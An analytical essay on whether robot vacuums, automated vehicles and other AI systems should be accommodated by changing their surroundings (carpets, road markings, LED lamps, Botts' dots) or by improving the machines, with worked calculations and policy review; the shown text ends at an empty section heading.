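# Should Environments Be Redesigned Around AI Failure Modes, or Only the Models Fixed?

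## Two ways to deal with a machine's mistakes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive taxis, read medical scans, fetch goods in warehouses and clean floors. Most of them work in places that people built for people. When such a system makes a mistake, its makers can change the system, for example by retraining the software or fitting a better sensor. Alternatively, somebody can change the place by repainting a road, moving a sofa, changing a clinic's routine or putting up a barrier. Different people are often responsible for the two repairs, since a manufacturer pays for a better sensor but the owner of a sofa has to move it. The choice also affects how well anyone can judge the machine, because a place arranged around human weaknesses may give people an advantage in a comparison.

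### The robot vacuum and the dark carpet

Sensors on the underside of a robot vacuum cleaner keep it from falling down stairs by shining infrared light at the floor and checking for a reflection. Little light comes back past the edge of a stair, so the robot retreats. A nearly black carpet also reflects little light, so the robot can treat it as a drop. eufy's help page *Why Is RoboVac Not Suitable for Black Flooring or Carpet?* describes the fault as common to all robot vacuums with infrared drop sensors. iRobot's *Error 6. Roomba® 500* says that some Roomba models may back away or spin, and then report an error.

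For *Interventions and Expectations of Robot Vacuum Cleaner Users Towards Interior Components*, Zengin (2026) interviewed sixteen owners in Turkey. One had dark navy carpets in her kitchen, where the robot turned on the spot and lost its map of the home. Her household now shuts the kitchen door and cleans that room without the robot, and she says she will never buy a dark carpet.

Her solution is a setting change. A *setting* is everything around an AI system that affects its performance: infrastructure, objects, interfaces, workflows and people's habits. A *setting change* alters those surroundings so that the machine makes fewer mistakes or its mistakes do less harm. A *model change* alters the AI system itself, including its training, software and sensors.

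The manufacturers mostly recommend changing the room. iRobot tells owners to block off the dark area with a "virtual wall", an accessory that marks a line the robot will not cross. eufy suggests boundary strips on the floor or a no-go zone that the owner draws in an app. The no-go zone is a borderline case because nothing in the room moves, but the owner still does the work. All of these measures stop the robot from stalling on the dark carpet, but they leave the carpet uncleaned.

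Owners can also make a crude model change. For homes without stairs, Anker's *Do eufy RoboVacs Work on Dark Floors?* suggests covering the drop sensors with light-coloured tape. The robot will then cross dark carpet, but it would also drive off the top of a staircase. Roborock, another manufacturer, gives owners no way to disable the sensors because, it says, most homes need them.

A better repair would let the vacuum distinguish a dark floor from a drop. *Using a Distance Sensor to Detect Deviations in a Planar Surface* (2024) describes a method using a miniature time-of-flight sensor, which sends out light and times its return. Such sensors normally reduce the signal to a distance, but the researchers kept the raw signal because it also contains information about a surface's shape and how it reflects light. They fitted a Gaussian mixture (a statistical model that describes data as a blend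 of bell curves) to a small set of readings from flat surfaces. A reading that is very improbable under the fitted model probably comes from an object, a hole or a drop. The method outperformed alternatives that used only the derived distances, and in an example application it let a mobile robot avoid obstacles and cliffs. A model change for this kind of fault is therefore technically possible, though a laboratory method doesn't fix the vacuums already in people's homes.

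The robot's failure on the dark carpet is part of its *error profile*, which describes under what conditions, how often and how badly a person or machine fails. By declaring black floors unsuitable, eufy narrows the robot's *operating domain*, which is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers designed it to work.

Some owners go much further than shutting doors. Among Zengin's interviewees, one hired a carpenter to change the legs of a bed, one folded carpet fringes under and glued them down, and one broke out a bathroom threshold and later learned that shops sell ramps for the purpose. Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) interviewed 30 Roomba owners for *My Roomba Is Rambo* and found that 27 had altered their homes for the robot, a practice called "Roombarization". One had replaced a refrigerator to get enough clearance underneath. These owners were enthusiasts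 from an online forum, so 27 in 30 is not a reliable rate for owners in general, and neither study measured how much better the robots cleaned afterwards. Still, many people will evidently alter their homes around a machine's mistakes without being forced to.

### Ground prepared for someone else

A robot vacuum cleaner can mistake a carpet for a cliff. People are also prone to particular kinds of mistakes, but their surroundings arguably hide these mistakes.

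The argument begins with the fact that people misperceive things, as drivers routinely do. *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* (2024), a review of research on human steering, notes that people judge distance poorly and that the benefit of having two eyes falls rapidly beyond about ten metres. A driver waiting in a queue can roll slowly forward without noticing, because the image of the car ahead grows too gradually for human vision to register. Drivers are also prone to distraction, haste and temper.

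Designers then arrange settings to catch or prevent such errors. The same review calls the road network a niche that humans designed around their own abilities to perceive and move. Brake lights are a familiar example of this kind of design. Such a road is a *human-tuned setting*, one that people designed to fit human abilities and compensate for human weaknesses.

If both of those points hold, a machine in a setting tuned for humans is tested under conditions that compensate for human weaknesses it may not share (a laser rangefinder measures distance directly) but not for its own. An early, informal version of this argument appears in a reader's comment on the security writer Bruce Schneier's 2019 blog post about experiments on Tesla cars.

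The argument seems right, but it supports only a modest conclusion about measurement. It does not establish that machines would outperform people in environments designed for machines, or that anyone owes them such environments, which is a question for law and ethics. Its premise about design also holds better in some places than others. The 2024 review describes old European city centres that developed piecemeal, with two-way streets too narrow for two vehicles to pass. Nobody designed those streets to suit human drivers, who just cope with them. Designing for people also sometimes suits machines very well. According to the review, an automated vehicle can keep its lane better than a person can on a motorway, where the lanes are straight and of constant width. The machines' handicap therefore varies from place to place and has to be measured.

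### Four cells instead of two

Measuring it takes a *four-way comparison*, which compares people and machines in both human-tuned and machine-tuned settings. The robot vacuum again supplies an example.

| | Human-tuned setting | Machine-tuned setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Person** | A: a person vacuums an ordinary home | B: a person vacuums a home altered for the robot |
| **Machine** | C: the robot vacuums the same ordinary home | D: the robot vacuums the altered home |

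The usual comparison fills only cells A and C. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person misses 10 of every 100 patches of floor and the robot misses 20, so the robot looks twice as bad. In the altered home, the robot misses only 8. If the person still misses 10 there, the alteration has helped only the robot, which now does better than the person. If the person's misses fall to 4, the altered home is easier for both, and the person is still ahead. Cells A and C are the same in both cases, so the usual comparison can't show which one is true.

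The alteration reduces the machine's errors by C − D and the person's by A − B. The part of the benefit specific to the machine is therefore (C − D) − (A − B), which is 12 in the first story and 6 in the second. A buyer can compare A, the person's errors before the alteration, with D, the machine's errors after it, to see the combined effect of the machine and the building work, but not how much of that effect is due to the machine.

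Test designers have long worried about this. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) presents the same exercise as a raw string of characters and as a picture. Both contain the same information, but people would typically score much better with the picture. The paper compares testing people on sequences of bits to testing some machines in human-centred environments. It proposes that a fair interface should neither add information about the task nor hide any.

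That rule suits a test better than a home. People buy a virtual wall because it gives the robot information it lacked. Changing the environment in this way can be sensible at home, even though it would count as cheating in a test of the robot's ability.

Four cells will not make a comparison completely fair either. Canaan and Togelius (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, reviewed claims about contests between people and game-playing AI, identified the ways such a contest can be unfair, and concluded that no completely fair comparison exists. The four-way version can be unfair because someone must decide how much effort to spend tuning each setting, and people have been refining human-tuned settings for much longer. Even a well-matched test records performance, which may differ from underlying competence, a distinction that *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) discusses.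 The extra cells do help check whether a result is due to the machine or to the environment it was tested in.

### Enveloping

The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the term *enveloping* for reshaping the world to fit limited machines. *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2011) explains that in robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. A dishwasher comes with its envelope, a closed waterproof box that lets it clean dishes with a much simpler mechanism than a robot would need to wash glasses at a sink. Syndicate's introduction to a symposium on a later book by Floridi points out that the clean dishes are indistinguishable from hand-washed ones, although the process is drastically different.

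Factories enveloped their robots, fitting the environment to the machines' limits, but only within their own walls. Floridi claims that enveloping has since spread into everyday life, largely unnoticed. In 2011 he attributed the progress of driverless vehicles to surroundings that increasingly suited their limited capacities, and not to real machine intelligence. That explanation is too one-sided now that the models have improved so much, but people still adapt environments to machines. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes a system in which AI coding agents improve the skills of physical robots by trial and error. Before the agents start, people help construct an "agent-friendly" environment with safety limits, automatic checking of results and an automatic reset after each attempt. People do this work once for all the project's robots, whereas every household with a robot vacuum has to make its own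 changes, such as raising the bed.

Floridi worries that technologies might shape our surroundings and then require us to adjust to them, because adjusting is "the best, or sometimes the only, way to make things work". A dishwasher raises little difficulty because its envelope is a box under the counter, but a robot vacuum's envelope is the home, where people live. *Enveloping the World*, the abstract of a later talk, leaves open whether our technologies will empower or constrain us. The 2011 essay advises refusing the worst distortions and knowingly tolerating others, especially those that matter little or are temporary, with a better design on its way.

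Others see an envelope as protection for people. *AI and the path to envelopment* argues that society should worry less about making opaque algorithms transparent and instead confine AI-powered machines to small physical or virtual environments where they can work without hurting anyone. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) adds that a simpler environment leaves less room for unintended situations and helps people know what to expect, as they already know to keep clear of trains. It also warns that envelopes can be restrictive and had not yet been proven to work for ethical problems in connected devices.

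Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) tested a version of the idea in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*. In their setup, a person makes small changes to the surroundings to limit the incidental damage an agent may do while pursuing its assigned task. They reported that this reduced the side effects without making the agent worse at its task, and they also studied how willing people were to make such changes. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes the agent in this arrangement as unaware of its side effects, so it learns nothing from them and the person has to keep working to prevent them.

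Whoever builds an envelope first needs to know the machine's weaknesses. *AI and the path to envelopment* lists training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries as the minimum to know. The same knowledge can also be used to change the model. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) presents a system called WEDGE that looks for measurable conditions in which a particular indoor navigation program fails, and checks that each one is a real weakness. It then generates simulated 3D rooms that expose the weakness but are still easy enough for the program to learn from. A furniture designer could also use this diagnosis, so identifying a program's weaknesses does not settle who should act on them.

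### Five questions about any setting change

Some setting changes are worth having and others merely move the trouble elsewhere. Five questions help to tell them apart.

1. **Does the change also help people?** One father told Sung and colleagues that his children now picked up their toys before bed because the robot would be out early in the morning, and that the whole family had become neater. By contrast, one of Zengin's interviewees likes rugs, and would give them up purely for the robot's sake.

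2. **How complete is its coverage?** *Coverage* is the share of real encounters in which the setting change is present and working. A Roomba owner in the 2007 study took the robot to his parents' house, which nobody had adapted, and found himself hovering over it because of all the things it could choke on. Coverage at home might have been close to complete. At his parents' house it was nil.

3. **What happens where the change is missing?** A robot without a virtual wall stalls on the dark carpet, which is a nuisance. A robot with tape over its drop sensors depends entirely on there being no stairs, and if its owner moves house and forgets the tape, it falls. The worse the failure outside the adapted area, the more the gaps in coverage matter.

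4. **Who pays, and did they agree?** *Risk transfer* means moving danger, cost or legal blame from those who deploy a system to others. The household that pays a carpenter to raise its bed has at least chosen the robot. A *bystander*, a person exposed to a system who neither chose nor operates it, has made no such choice. Sometimes the deployer pays. A driverless taxi from the American company Waymo cannot leave if a passenger has left a door ajar, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company was testing a scheme in Atlanta that alerts nearby delivery drivers, who come and shut it for a fee. Fortune (2026) described one offer there of $6.25 for accepting the job and $5 more for completing it, and payments of up to $24 in Los Angeles.

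5. **Does the change weaken the reason to improve the model?** Waymo pays again for every open door, so it has a standing reason to fit doors that close themselves, and the companies in the Atlanta pilot expect future vehicles to have them. A vacuum manufacturer pays nothing when a customer buys a paler carpet, and may never hear about it.

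## Roads built for human eyes and reactions

Road engineers have to make assumptions about drivers, such as how quickly they react or how wide a stripe must be for them to notice it. Engineers have put numbers on some of these assumptions, which makes it possible to check how far a road is tuned to humans and whether that tuning hurts machines. Sometimes it helps them, because engineers leave a lot of room for slow human reactions and a machine that reacts quickly gets the same room. But engineers also let lamps flicker at any rate that people can't see, and a camera can miss such a lamp completely.

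### Room for slow reactions

American highway designers work with *stopping sight distance*, the length of road that a driver needs to see ahead in order to stop before hitting something. In feet, the formula is:

1.47Vt + 1.075V²/a

Here V is the speed in miles per hour, t is the driver's reaction time in seconds, and a is the deceleration in feet per second squared. The first term is the distance the car covers before the driver brakes (1.47 converts miles per hour to feet per second). The second is the distance it covers while braking.

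The standard assumptions for stopping distance are a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and a deceleration of 11.2 ft/s², about a third of the acceleration due to gravity. At 60 mph the car covers about 220 feet before braking and 346 feet while braking, for a total of 566 feet. If a computer drove the same car and reacted in half a second, the reaction distance would fall to 44 feet. The braking distance would still be 346 feet because the tyres and brakes are the same, so the total would be 390 feet.

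On a road that gives drivers exactly the view they need, the computer therefore has about 176 feet to spare. By the same formula, it could drive at 73 mph and still stop within 566 feet, or it could stay at 60 mph and brake at only 7.4 ft/s², which would be useful on a slippery surface.

This complicates the argument that human-tuned settings put machines at a disadvantage. The road does hide people's slow reactions, as the argument predicts, but it does so by giving everybody more room, including machines. People would be at a disadvantage on a road built for half-second reactions, with sharper bends and hill crests.

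The half-second is only an assumption for this example, though, and reaction time starts only when the driver or the computer detects the obstacle. At 60 mph, a computer that recognises a dark object in its lane only 300 feet away will hit it however fast it reacts, because braking alone takes 346 feet at the standard deceleration. A long view of the road compensates for slow reactions much more than for a failure to recognise what is ahead.

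### Lamps that cameras miss

Many traffic signals, electronic signs and vehicle lamps now use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), and switching them on and off very quickly is the usual way to control their brightness. A lamp that shines for a fifth of each cycle looks dimmer than one that shines for half of it, but to a person both look steady. A camera collects light only during its exposure, so the lamp appears to be off if the whole exposure falls in the dark part of the cycle, a problem engineers call *LED flicker*.

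The rules for these lamps are designed around human vision. *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* (Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the main restriction is a minimum frequency of 90 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second), which keeps people from noticing the flicker. Above that limit, lighting engineers can choose any frequency and any lit fraction, and they typically don't consider cameras. AASHTO's *Machine Vision Interface with Light Emitting Diode (LED) Traffic Control Device Displays* (2020), a research proposal from the association of American state highway officials, gives a preliminary range of 60 to 240 Hz for the LED equipment already on the roads.

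A lamp that runs at 90 Hz and shines for 20% of each cycle is dark for 8.9 of every 11.1 milliseconds (ms). A camera with a 1 ms exposure misses its light if the exposure starts in the first 7.9 ms of the dark phase, because the exposure then ends before the lamp turns back on. This happens in about 71% of frames (7.9/11.1).

More generally, the share of missed frames is the dark fraction of the cycle minus the frequency multiplied by the exposure time, or zero if that comes out negative. For the 90 Hz lamp this is 0.8 − (90 × 0.001) = 0.71. Raising the frequency shortens the dark phase until the exposure can no longer fit inside it:

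| Lamp frequency | One cycle | Dark phase | 1 ms exposures that miss the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 Hz | 11.1 ms | 8.9 ms | 71% |
| 200 Hz | 5 ms | 4 ms | 60% |
| 500 Hz | 2 ms | 1.6 ms | 30% |
| 1,000 Hz | 1 ms | 0.8 ms | None |

These percentages assume that exposures start at random points in the lamp's cycle. A real camera takes frames at regular intervals, which can make detection more reliable or much less so. At 30 frames per second, a 90 Hz lamp completes exactly three cycles between frames, so every exposure falls at the same point in the cycle and the camera captures the lamp either every time or never. If the lamp runs at 90.1 Hz instead, the exposures drift slowly through the cycle, and the lamp vanishes for about seven seconds, comes back for three, and vanishes again. Software can fill in one missing frame using the previous one, but in seven seconds at 60 mph a car travels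 more than 600 feet, which is farther than a human driver needs to react and stop.

In a similar example from Wittpahl and colleagues, a 180 Hz lamp looks steady to a camera recording 30 frames per second, but a 180.5 Hz lamp appears to brighten and fade every two seconds. They compare this rhythm to a turn signal. A flickering headlamp might therefore make a car look as if it is about to turn.

#### Changing the camera

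The simplest repair is to lengthen the exposure to at least one full lamp cycle, about 11 ms for a 90 Hz lamp, so that it always captures a pulse. Wittpahl and colleagues simulated 24 combinations of lamp frequency, lit fraction and exposure time, and found that lamps were easier to tell from the background with an 11 ms exposure than with a 5 ms one. Their model was deliberately simple and did not represent any actual sensor.

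The drawback is blur, because a car at 60 mph moves about an inch in 1 ms and almost a foot in 11 ms. Cameras on automated vehicles normally use short exposures to limit blur, and they also need them in bright daylight.

Manufacturers have therefore tried other methods. Sumner (2020), in *Describing and Sampling the LED Flicker Signal*, noted that sensor makers had begun to sell chips with built-in flicker mitigation, but considered the problem far from solved. Ford's patent *Systems and methods for reducing flicker artifacts in imaged light sources* describes adding an event-based camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. The system uses this camera to measure how a lamp flickers, predicts when the lamp will next be on, and delays the main camera's exposure until then.

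The same patent describes several technical obstacles. Event-based cameras had a resolution of at most about 0.3 megapixels, compared with about 8 for driver-assistance cameras and 16 for those in automated vehicles, so at ordinary city speeds they might not pick out the individual lights of a signal in time. Conventional high-speed cameras would produce a lot of data, use more power and need cooling. Two lamps on the same signal may also pulse out of step, and many cameras record a picture row by row, so half of a lamp can look lit and the other half dark.

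Testing has improved since then. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, published a standard for automotive image quality in March 2025. According to Image Engineering, a company that sells camera-testing equipment, the standard's measures include flicker. Carmakers can now compare cameras on a common scale, but testing cameras doesn't change the lamps.

#### Changing the lamps

Road authorities could instead buy lamps that pulse faster. A webinar page from ATSSA, the trade association of the American road-safety equipment industry, reports that experts regard frequencies above 200 Hz as a possible starting point. By the arithmetic above, 200 Hz would do little for a camera with a 1 ms exposure, which would still miss the example lamp in 60% of frames. But it would cut the exposure needed to guarantee capturing the lamp while lit from 11 ms to 5 ms, during which a car at 60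 mph moves about five inches. So 200 Hz makes sense mainly as a compromise, with road authorities changing the lamps and carmakers lengthening their cameras' exposures.

People might benefit too. *What the Flicker is going on here?* (Miller and Irvin, 2024) proposes much higher frequencies for vehicle lamps wherever manufacturers can't avoid pulsing, to protect people's health and comfort. If Miller and Irvin are right, the old limit was never well suited to human eyes either.

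The main difficulty is covering the signs, signals and cars already in use. AASHTO puts the life of LED signs and signals at 5 to 25 years and the age of a typical American car at about 12 years. Its research proposal called for work to start at once so that the results could go into standards due for revision. The estimated cost was $250,000 to $499,000, and the proposal is marked "Not Funded".

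A car will therefore meet old lamps for decades, along with the headlamps of other cars, which a road authority does not control. Missing a red light is also far worse than stalling on a dark carpet. Carmakers must still build cameras that cope with slow lamps, even if road authorities replace theirs. Buying faster lamps when the old ones wear out still seems worthwhile, since it makes the camera's task easier and may also help people.

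### What cameras need from paint

Lane lines cause less conflict, because mostly the same features help people and cameras see them. Both do better with lines that are wide, bright, continuous and different in colour from the road. Rain, glare and darkness hide paint from both, and textured markings that let water drain away help in wet weather.

The agreement isn't complete, however. Deegan and Jenkin (2026), in *Recommendations for Road Markings to Improve Machine Vision in Autonomous Driving*, point out that authorities have standardised markings for human perception for more than a century. They list three conditions in which markings that suit people may not work for cameras: low light, bad weather and high retroreflectivity. *Retroreflectivity* is how strongly a surface sends light back towards its source, and road crews increase it by embedding tiny glass beads in the stripe. Higher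 retroreflectivity generally helps human drivers at night, but if a stripe can be too reflective for a camera, making every marking brighter is not a safe rule for machines.

Deegan and Jenkin used imaging science, vehicle dynamics and experiments with road paint samples to identify four design factors in road markings that matter to cameras: spatial characteristics, colour, contrast and retroreflectivity. They recommended additions to the standards that would keep the existing requirements for human drivers. The proposal is modest, and its value depends on how often the two sets of requirements conflict on the road, which paint samples alone can't establish.

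Minnesota's transport department, MnDOT, considers it unclear how people and automated vehicles differ in what they need from pavement markings. The state was already studying how people respond to different line patterns, widths and contrasts, and wanted to know how the same features affect automated vehicles. MnDOT's *Pavement Markings to Support Automated Vehicles* (2025) reviewed policies and earlier studies and found little research on several of these features, including contrast markings and changes to the width and spacing of broken lines.

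Paola Iacomussi, a senior researcher at Italy's national metrology institute, takes a more radical view. In an interview in *AV Perception*, she explains that engineers still test signs, markings and road surfaces under conditions that standards set in the 1960s and 1970s, with a human observer as the reference. A traffic light, for example, has to look the right red to a person, and a camera must then identify the colour to infer "stop", although a machine could in principle receive that meaning directly. She wants standards to include a reference observer for sensors alongside the human one.

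Her diagnosis is persuasive, particularly about lamps. But if the shortcut sends a machine its instructions through a channel that people can't perceive, drivers and pedestrians can't tell when those instructions disagree with the visible signal. People also have to read the same road for as long as they drive, cycle or walk on it.

Research on the environments machines work in sometimes recommends improving the machines. *Traffic Sign Characteristics for Machine Vision Safety Benefits* examined the legibility of signs in images taken from 200, 400 and 500 feet. Small characters became harder to read with distance, and images taken at night-time light levels were poor. Although the paper was about sign design, one of its recommendations was to give vehicles high-quality cameras that can take pictures at night without motion blur.

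### Part 5 of the American manual

The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* is the national rulebook for signs, signals and road markings in the United States. The Federal Highway Administration published the 11th edition in December 2023, with a new Part 5 on automated vehicles. In *Introduction to Part 5 Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles*, Mukai (2024) calls Part 5 the first American regulatory standards document to guide road agencies in preparing for these vehicles. It is about six pages long and replaced a part about low-volume roads.

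California's version, Caltrans' *Chapter 5B. Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), lists what an agency should consider if it wants to accommodate automated vehicles. (Caltrans is the state's transport department.) The main items are:

- **Lines:** Lane and edge lines at least six inches wide, contrast markings on pale road surfaces, broken lines with uniform gaps, and dotted lines that continue the edge of the road past entrance and exit ramps.
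- **Signals:** The same number and placement of signal heads along a road, reflective borders around them, and attention to the refresh rate of LEDs.
- **Roadworks:** Prompt removal of old markings, because a vehicle may follow the remains of a line that no longer applies.
- **Cycle lanes:** Signs that show where a lane ends. Caltrans adds that vertical barriers make a separated lane easier for sensors to detect.

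Most of this would help people as well, since a human driver can also follow a ghost line through roadworks by mistake. The chapter sets out to describe markings that suit automated systems and also benefit human drivers, or at least don't make things worse for them. Some items mainly concern machines. For instance, Caltrans warns that an automated system may have trouble with a round green light directly above a turn-only lane.

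The chapter does not specify a refresh rate. According to ATSSA, the draft of the manual included the 200 Hz recommendation, but agencies now have only a reminder to consider refresh rates. Mukai reported in 2024 that an industry consortium was still studying how LED flicker affects machine vision.

#### How binding it is

The manual has four grades of text. According to WisDOT, Wisconsin's transport department, a "Standard" is mandatory, "Guidance" is a recommendation that agencies may deviate from, an "Option" is a permission, and "Support" is only information. Nearly everything in the chapter on devices for automated vehicles is Guidance or Support, and even the Guidance is only that agencies should consider the measures.

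The chapter's only Standard, and so its only compulsory rule, protects human drivers when signs are changed for machines. Any code added to a sign for machines to scan must be invisible to the human eye and must not make the sign less clear to people.

The federal agency had proposed to go further and require six-inch lines on freeways, expressways and ramps, and on all other roads with speed limits above 40 mph. One reason was research showing that machines detect wider lines more easily. As the agency explained in the Federal Register (2023), road authorities objected to the cost. A six-inch line takes 50 percent more material than a four-inch one, and crews have to renew it whenever they resurface the road or refresh its markings. Some commenters also doubted that the research justified such a broad requirement.

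Some authorities then raised a more serious problem, which was that they might respond to the higher price by painting no lines on roads where the manual does not require them. Several studies have found that lines reduce crashes on such roads too. A rule intended to make lines easier for machines to read could thus have left some roads with no lines for either machines or human drivers.

The agency dropped the requirement and kept four inches as the minimum. It added a note that six-inch edge lines can be safer than four-inch ones on every type of road, which is an argument about human drivers. Dropping the requirement was probably right, because although a uniform width helps machines somewhat, it matters less than whether a road has a line at all, and local authorities can better judge which of their roads need wider lines.

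#### What happened in 2026

States were due to adopt the new edition, or their own version of it, by 18 January 2026, the date on California's edition. Texas has its own Part 5, and TxDOT, the state's transport department, says its manual does not cover digital infrastructure, road geometry, minimum pavement condition, or how well agencies must maintain their signs and markings. These omissions matter because a six-inch line is no use once traffic has worn it away.

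A federal official said that the agency would work with late states and that financial penalties were unlikely, according to draft minutes of a January meeting of the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (NCUTCD, 2026), an advisory body that proposes changes to the manual.

The first revision of the new edition took effect on 5 March 2026 and contains only technical corrections (Federal Register, 2026). By law the agency must update the manual every four years, which is slow compared with software updates but fast compared with the replacement of a signal that stays up for 25 years.

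On 8 January the committee approved NCUTCD's *Dotted Edge Line Consistency Between Parts 3 and 5* (2026), which would align Part 5's advice on dotted edge lines with the manual's general rules for markings. Boudreau's *Chair's Message* (2026) reports that in June the committee also approved an item based on a national research programme's recommendations for Part 5. Neither vote changed the manual. According to NCUTCD's *Index of Approved Changes*, the committee's approval is not official rulemaking, and the federal agency decides what to include. Boudreau reports that the agency is working on a more substantive revision, which will need a formal public comment period.

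### Article 6c in Europe

European law imposes a duty where the American manual mostly offers advice, but the duty is vague. *Directive (EU) 2019/1936* (2019) added Article 6c to the EU's rules on road safety management. The article requires member states to pay "specific attention" to how easily human drivers and automated driver-assistance systems can read and detect road markings and signs. If the EU establishes common specifications, national procedures must take them into account. Until then, a country that has given the matter some attention can comply with almost any standard of road marking.

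The directive applies to the main trans-European routes, motorways and other primary roads, and to some EU-funded projects outside towns. An automated taxi in a city would spend most of its time on streets the directive does not cover.

A group of experts was to assess by June 2021 whether common specifications were worthwhile. Global Highways, a trade publication, reported that the pandemic had delayed the group and that its first results would not appear before spring 2022. The supporting research for the European Commission came out in March 2023. *Study on common specifications for road markings and road signs* (Babic, Babic and colleagues, 2023) compared national rules, reviewed research on human drivers and driver-assistance systems, and examined the technology then on the market.

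Their answer depends on how much the vehicle does by itself. Up to Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, where a car may steer and control its speed but a person must always watch the road, they found that markings and signs kept in good enough condition for people were generally sufficient. Higher levels need greater reliability, and for those they expected changes in maintenance, regulation and standards, and even some redesign of the roads.

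This division is sensible, but it assumes that a person will catch the machine's mistakes at Level 2, which is why human-grade paint is enough there. The road is adequate for the person and the machine together, but it may not be adequate for the machine alone. The researchers also found that some countries' visibility standards may not be good enough for either human drivers or assistance systems in all conditions.

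The European researchers identified fifteen opportunities for common rules. Several resemble the American list, including a minimum line width, contrast markings on concrete, uniform broken lines and better removal of old markings. Others would set minimum visibility levels for daytime, dry nights and wet nights. The European list also covers maintenance, which the Texas manual leaves out. Among innovations, however, the researchers saw the greatest potential in digital maps, communication between vehicles and infrastructure, and combining several sensors, which is a change to the model and requires no paint.

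#### Do the benefits cover the cost?

The researchers tried to answer this in two ways. A break-even analysis calculates how many crashes a measure would have to prevent to cover its extra cost. With invented figures, if better lines cost an extra €1 million a year and an average crash costs society €100,000, the lines must prevent ten crashes a year. A social cost-benefit analysis also estimates how many crashes the lines would prevent and the monetary value of preventing them.

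Both analyses covered only markings, because the experts thought too little was known about how signs affect driver-assistance systems. Both suggested tentatively that common specifications could improve safety. But Babic and colleagues call the size of the effect "highly disputable", because many other things influence road safety and the data had gaps. Their calculations give a government some reason to try better markings, but not a reliable estimate of what it would get for its money.

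The study was advisory, so it did not by itself change any country's obligations. Under Article 6c, the Commission and the member states still decide whether to set common specifications and at what level.

#### Who sells the paint

Companies that make road markings have a commercial interest in the outcome. Tshabangu and Nuyttens, who work for the manufacturer 3M, argue that driver-assistance systems require better road markings. *Road Markings and Autonomous Driving Systems*, an article hosted by the marking maker Swarco, maintains that markings will remain crucial for every type of guidance system. Dingess, who wrote it, is the policy director of a global road-marking alliance. He was responding to predictions in the press that vehicles would one day need no signals, signs or markings.

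The ERF, a European road-industry federation, has also proposed a "150 x 150" formula, described in Global Highways. Lines would be 150 mm wide (about six inches) and have a retroreflectivity above 150 millicandelas per square metre per lux in dry conditions. This unit compares the light a driver receives from the line with the light that falls on it. The ERF designed the formula only for the human eye, but the article reports that several studies have since found that it works very well for machines.

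The suppliers may still be right, since road agencies that don't sell paint have reached similar conclusions about six-inch lines. But suppliers have little reason to investigate whether a better camera would solve the problem more cheaply. Companies that make vehicle technology have an interest too, because they save effort whenever a public authority makes the road easier to read. When Deegan and Jenkin spoke at the ATSSA webinar on flicker, Deegan worked for Valeo, which makes vehicle cameras, and Jenkin worked for the chip company NVIDIA.

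### Botts' dots

California is the clearest case of a road authority removing something that helped people while it prepared for machines. *Botts' dots* are small raised bumps that mark the lanes on the state's freeways. Elbert Dysart Botts, a Caltrans scientist, developed them in the 1950s. Drivers can see them, and can hear and feel them when a car drifts out of its lane. LAist's *Those White 'Botts' Dots' On The Freeway Are Being Retired* put their number at up to 20 million.

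In 2017 Caltrans began replacing the dots and the old four-inch lines with six-inch stripes of tape or thermoplastic full of reflective glass beads. It planned to restripe more than 50,000 lane-miles of state highway within a decade. Crews would stop installing dots and would remove existing ones only when they resurfaced roads.

Caltrans officials gave different reasons for the change. The department's director, Malcolm Dougherty, told a radio station that Caltrans was changing its standards because automated vehicles can follow painted lines but have difficulty with the dots. CleanTechnica's *Caltrans Is Already Modifying California's Roads For Self-Driving Cars* quotes the interview. A Caltrans spokesman, Michael Comeaux, emphasised maintenance to LAist. The dots had lasted about ten years in tests in the 1950s, but were thought to last only six months under modern traffic. Workers had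 to replace them by hand, a few feet from cars moving at freeway speed.

*Staying in Your Lane Just Got Easier* (2017), from Caltrans' own newsletter, put human drivers first. The department expected the stripes to help older drivers, truckers and anyone driving in the rain, and added that they would also guide autonomous vehicles better. It had consulted Tesla and Google about the change. Part of the money came from a state road-repair law, so the public helped pay for something that would also benefit those companies. The extra expense was probably moderate, since crews would do most of the work during ordinary restriping.

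These reasons are compatible, but they justify different changes. A vehicle that can't follow dots needs a painted line, but it doesn't obviously need the dots removed. LAist repeated a claim that the dots confuse self-driving vehicles and make them stray, but gave no evidence for it. Caltrans now advises agencies to use raised markers only as a supplement to painted lines, so a road can still have both. The case for removing the dots altogether must therefore rest on their short life and the danger to the workers who replace them, which are good reasons with or without automated vehicles.

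#### The lost warning

The objection is that the dots could wake a driver who had fallen asleep, which a brighter stripe can't do. Larry Zwart, a 69-year-old driver from Huntington Beach, described falling asleep at the wheel and waking to the vibration as his car crossed the dots. He believed they had saved his life.

Caltrans replied that a six-year study had found no appreciable effect of the dots on accident rates. If that is correct, Californians gave up very little safety on average. Zwart's story shows that the dots can wake a driver, but not how often they do or whether he would have crashed without them. Some dots also came loose within six months, leaving gaps where drivers got no warning.

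The study is weaker evidence than it sounds, however. LAist reported the result as Caltrans described it, without explaining which roads the researchers had compared or how many crashes they had counted. A rate for all accidents could also hide an effect on a rare kind, such as crashes in which the driver falls asleep. A better test would compare the number of crashes caused by drifting out of a lane on similar roads with and without dots.

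The new stripes also aren't used above 3,000 feet, where snowploughs would scrape off the thermoplastic. Caltrans uses ordinary paint there and renews it when it is damaged. People and machines therefore go without the improved line on roads where snow and ice already make driving harder.

A lane-departure system can replace the lost warning by reading the painted line and alerting a driver who drifts across it, and the wider stripe may make that system more reliable. But the dots warned everyone who drove over them, including drowsy drivers in old cars without such a system. For those drivers, the change removed a protection without replacing it. Rumble strips, which are grooves cut into the road surface, could restore the warning for everybody while leaving the painted line for cameras to follow.

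## Laboratory comparisons of human and machine vision

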